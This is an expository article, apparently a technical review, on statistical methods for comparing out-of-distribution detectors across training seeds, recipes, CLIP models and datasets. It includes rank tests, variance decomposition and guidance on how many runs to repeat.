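If all 22 scores were equally good, their average ranks would all be near 11.5 and the statistic would be small. When it is large, Conover's test compares the scores in pairs. The researchers form groups in which no two scores differ significantly. If, among scores A, B and C, only A and C differ significantly, then A and B form one group and B and C form another. The top group contains the score with the best average rank.

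There are 231 pairs among 22 scores, so testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about 12 false differences if all scores were equal. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier checked for this by applying a correction for multiple tests. Every score in a reported top group stayed there, but some scores outside the group might belong in it too. The analysis is therefore stronger evidence that a score is among the best than that it is not.

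On the VGG-13, energy and maximum logit were repeatedly among the winners for near OOD inputs under all three training methods. For far OOD inputs, the top groups mostly contained scores that measure distances or angles in feature space. This pattern held across seeds and training methods, although the exact winners changed. It did not hold for the vision transformer, where scores that measure the error in reconstructing an input from a few main directions did better.

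The near OOD result agrees with Szyc and colleagues' ranking on CIFAR-100 images. The researchers' switch from AUGRC to FPR95 mostly made the best scores harder to tell apart. The AUGRC winner stayed in the top group in 83% of 48 cases, but the groups grew from 2.5 to 4.1 members on average.

Five seeds alone would have been too few for these tests, because even if one detector beats another in all five runs, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.0625, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The analysis gets its statistical power from pooling results across several data sets and OOD collections. However, many of these results come from the same networks, so there are fewer independent repeats than blocks.

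Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tried to predict good detectors for a new network from the geometry of its features, without OOD data. They fitted the rule on VGG-13 networks and tested it on ResNet-18 networks. The best score on the predicted shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the best possible result than the strongest fixed choice did. But the shortlists contained about eight of the 22 scores, and the comparison used only the best of them. Compared with random shortlists of the same size, the improvement was 36% for near and middle OOD inputs and 65% for far ones. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned vision transformers, random shortlists did about as well as the predicted ones.

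### Many recipes, one network each

Krumpl and colleagues covered many more training recipes but had only one network for each. They related AUROC to accuracy and also used an analysis of variance to divide the differences in AUROC among their possible causes. The type of OOD data (near, far, extreme or synthetic) accounted for 34% of the variance. The interaction between network and detector accounted for another 21%, more than either did alone.

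An interaction means that the best detector depends on the network. Suppose detector A has an AUROC of 90% on one network and 80% on another, and detector B has 80% and 90%. Both detectors average 85%, as do both networks, so the interaction accounts for all the variation.

Each recipe was used to train only one network, so the 21% includes the effect of the seed as well as the recipe. The residual of about 11% can't be used to estimate the seed effect, because it must come from differences between OOD collections of the same type. Training even a few of the recipes with several seeds would show how much of the interaction is due to chance.

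A Friedman test across 56 networks found clear differences among the 21 detectors, with a statistic of 468. The statistic would reach its maximum of 56 × 20 = 1,120 if the detectors ranked in the same order on every network. The ratio of 468 to 1,120 is 0.42, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.41 between two networks. A benchmark on one network therefore helps predict the ranking on another, but it is far from sufficient for choosing the best detector.

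SCALE, which rescales activations, had the best average rank, at 5.15 (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 6.22). GRAM followed at 6.54 (5.84 to 7.24). SCALE, ASH and ReAct did best, or nearly best, on the standard network, the kind on which researchers usually develop detectors. GRAM's AUROC fell by only 1.7 points on average when the recipe changed, so a detector like GRAM is the safer choice for a network with an unusual recipe.

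MSP was also still weaker on misclassified images when averaged over these networks. Its AUROC was 90.7% for correctly classified ID images and 67.7% for misclassified ones. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found a larger gap in the same direction with a different set-up, where the AUROC for misclassified images was about 50%.

### Frozen models and new data sets

CLIP users usually don't retrain the model, so they don't need to worry about training seeds. They still need to know whether the best detector on a benchmark is also the best for their own images. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven detectors with CLIP on 17 ID data sets. The table gives FPR95 in percent for six of these data sets. NegLabel compares an image with class names and with thousands of unrelated words.

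| ID data | MSP | MCM | GL-MCM | Maximum logit | Energy | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68 | 61 | 51 | 75 | 97 | 96 | 47 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 65 | 78 | 39 | 89 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 77 | 23 | 47 | 2 | 21 | 2 | 2 |
| MNIST | 35 | 32 | 32 | 24 | 33 | 0 | 70 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98 | 98 | 88 | 61 | 22 | 0 | 38 |
| Quickdraw (sketches) | 97 | 97 | 96 | 40 | 16 | 0 | 45 |

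Every detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one of the 17 data sets. The Mahalanobis detector accepted almost no OOD inputs on satellite images and sketches but accepted 96% of them on ImageNet.

The formulas explain part of this. MCM ranks images approximately by their maximum similarity minus the mean similarity, as a softmax score does at a high temperature, while maximum logit ranks them by the maximum alone. Bird photographs have high absolute similarity to the names of bird species, which MCM does not use. On ImageNet, ID images differ from OOD images in how far the best class stands out from the others, so MCM does better than maximum logit there.

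In a second test, De la Jara and colleagues compared three vision-language models on 13 ID data sets or groups of data sets, using the five detectors that need only class names. The top-ranked detector depended on the model in seven of the 13. To check these results, the researchers randomly resampled the images and calibration data 5,000 times. In 33 of the 39 combinations of model and data, the same detector ranked first in more than 95% of the resamples. Close results in the other six combinations could affect some of the seven changes in ranking, but they can't explain the large differences in the table.

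Resampling images is a reasonable way to repeat the test for someone who will use exactly these models. It gives no information about a newly trained CLIP, because the three models differ in design and training data as well as by chance. The ID data sets also matter more than the number of images, and some of the 17 are closely related, such as two versions of ImageNet.

Some reversals in the ranking of detectors are unavoidable. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that any change to a score that alters the order of some inputs lowers AUROC for some possible ID and OOD data. They consider two inputs whose order the change reverses. If the one that originally scored higher is the only ID input and the other is the only OOD input, AUROC falls from 100% to 0%. Real data are less extreme, so some detectors can still do well on most data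 sets that users care about, but experiments are needed to identify them.

### Choosing what to repeat

More seeds improve a claim about one recipe and one data set, but do little for a claim about new data sets. Suppose the true difference between two detectors varies across data sets with a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{data}}$ and across training runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$. With $d$ data sets and $r$ runs on each, the average difference has a variance of

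$$\text{Var}(\bar\Delta)=\frac{\sigma_{\text{data}}^2}{d}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{d\,r}$$

If the standard deviation is 6 points between data sets and 3 points between seeds, four data sets with five runs each give a standard error of 3.1 points. Increasing to 100 runs on each data set lowers it only to 3.0. Twenty data sets with one run each also require 20 networks, but give a standard error of 1.5 points. Because single runs can't show how much results vary between seeds, it is useful to add a second or third run on some of the data sets.

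Repeated runs also repeat any systematic mistake in the test. *In or Out?* reports that in some common OOD test sets for ImageNet, more than half of the images contain an object from a known class. A detector that correctly treats such an image as ID is marked wrong in every run. Tuning on the test sets has a similar effect. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) describes a series of detectors whose reported results improve while their results on held-out OOD data sets do not.

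The average over many runs is the right quantity for comparing methods, but a user deploys one network and may need to know how bad an unlucky run can be. If runs are independent and use the same recipe, the chance that the next one is worse than all $n$ earlier ones is $1/(n+1)$. This is 17% after five runs, 9% after ten and 5% after 19. A user who can measure the detector on the network they will deploy needs fewer runs, but that requires OOD examples similar to those the network will receive.
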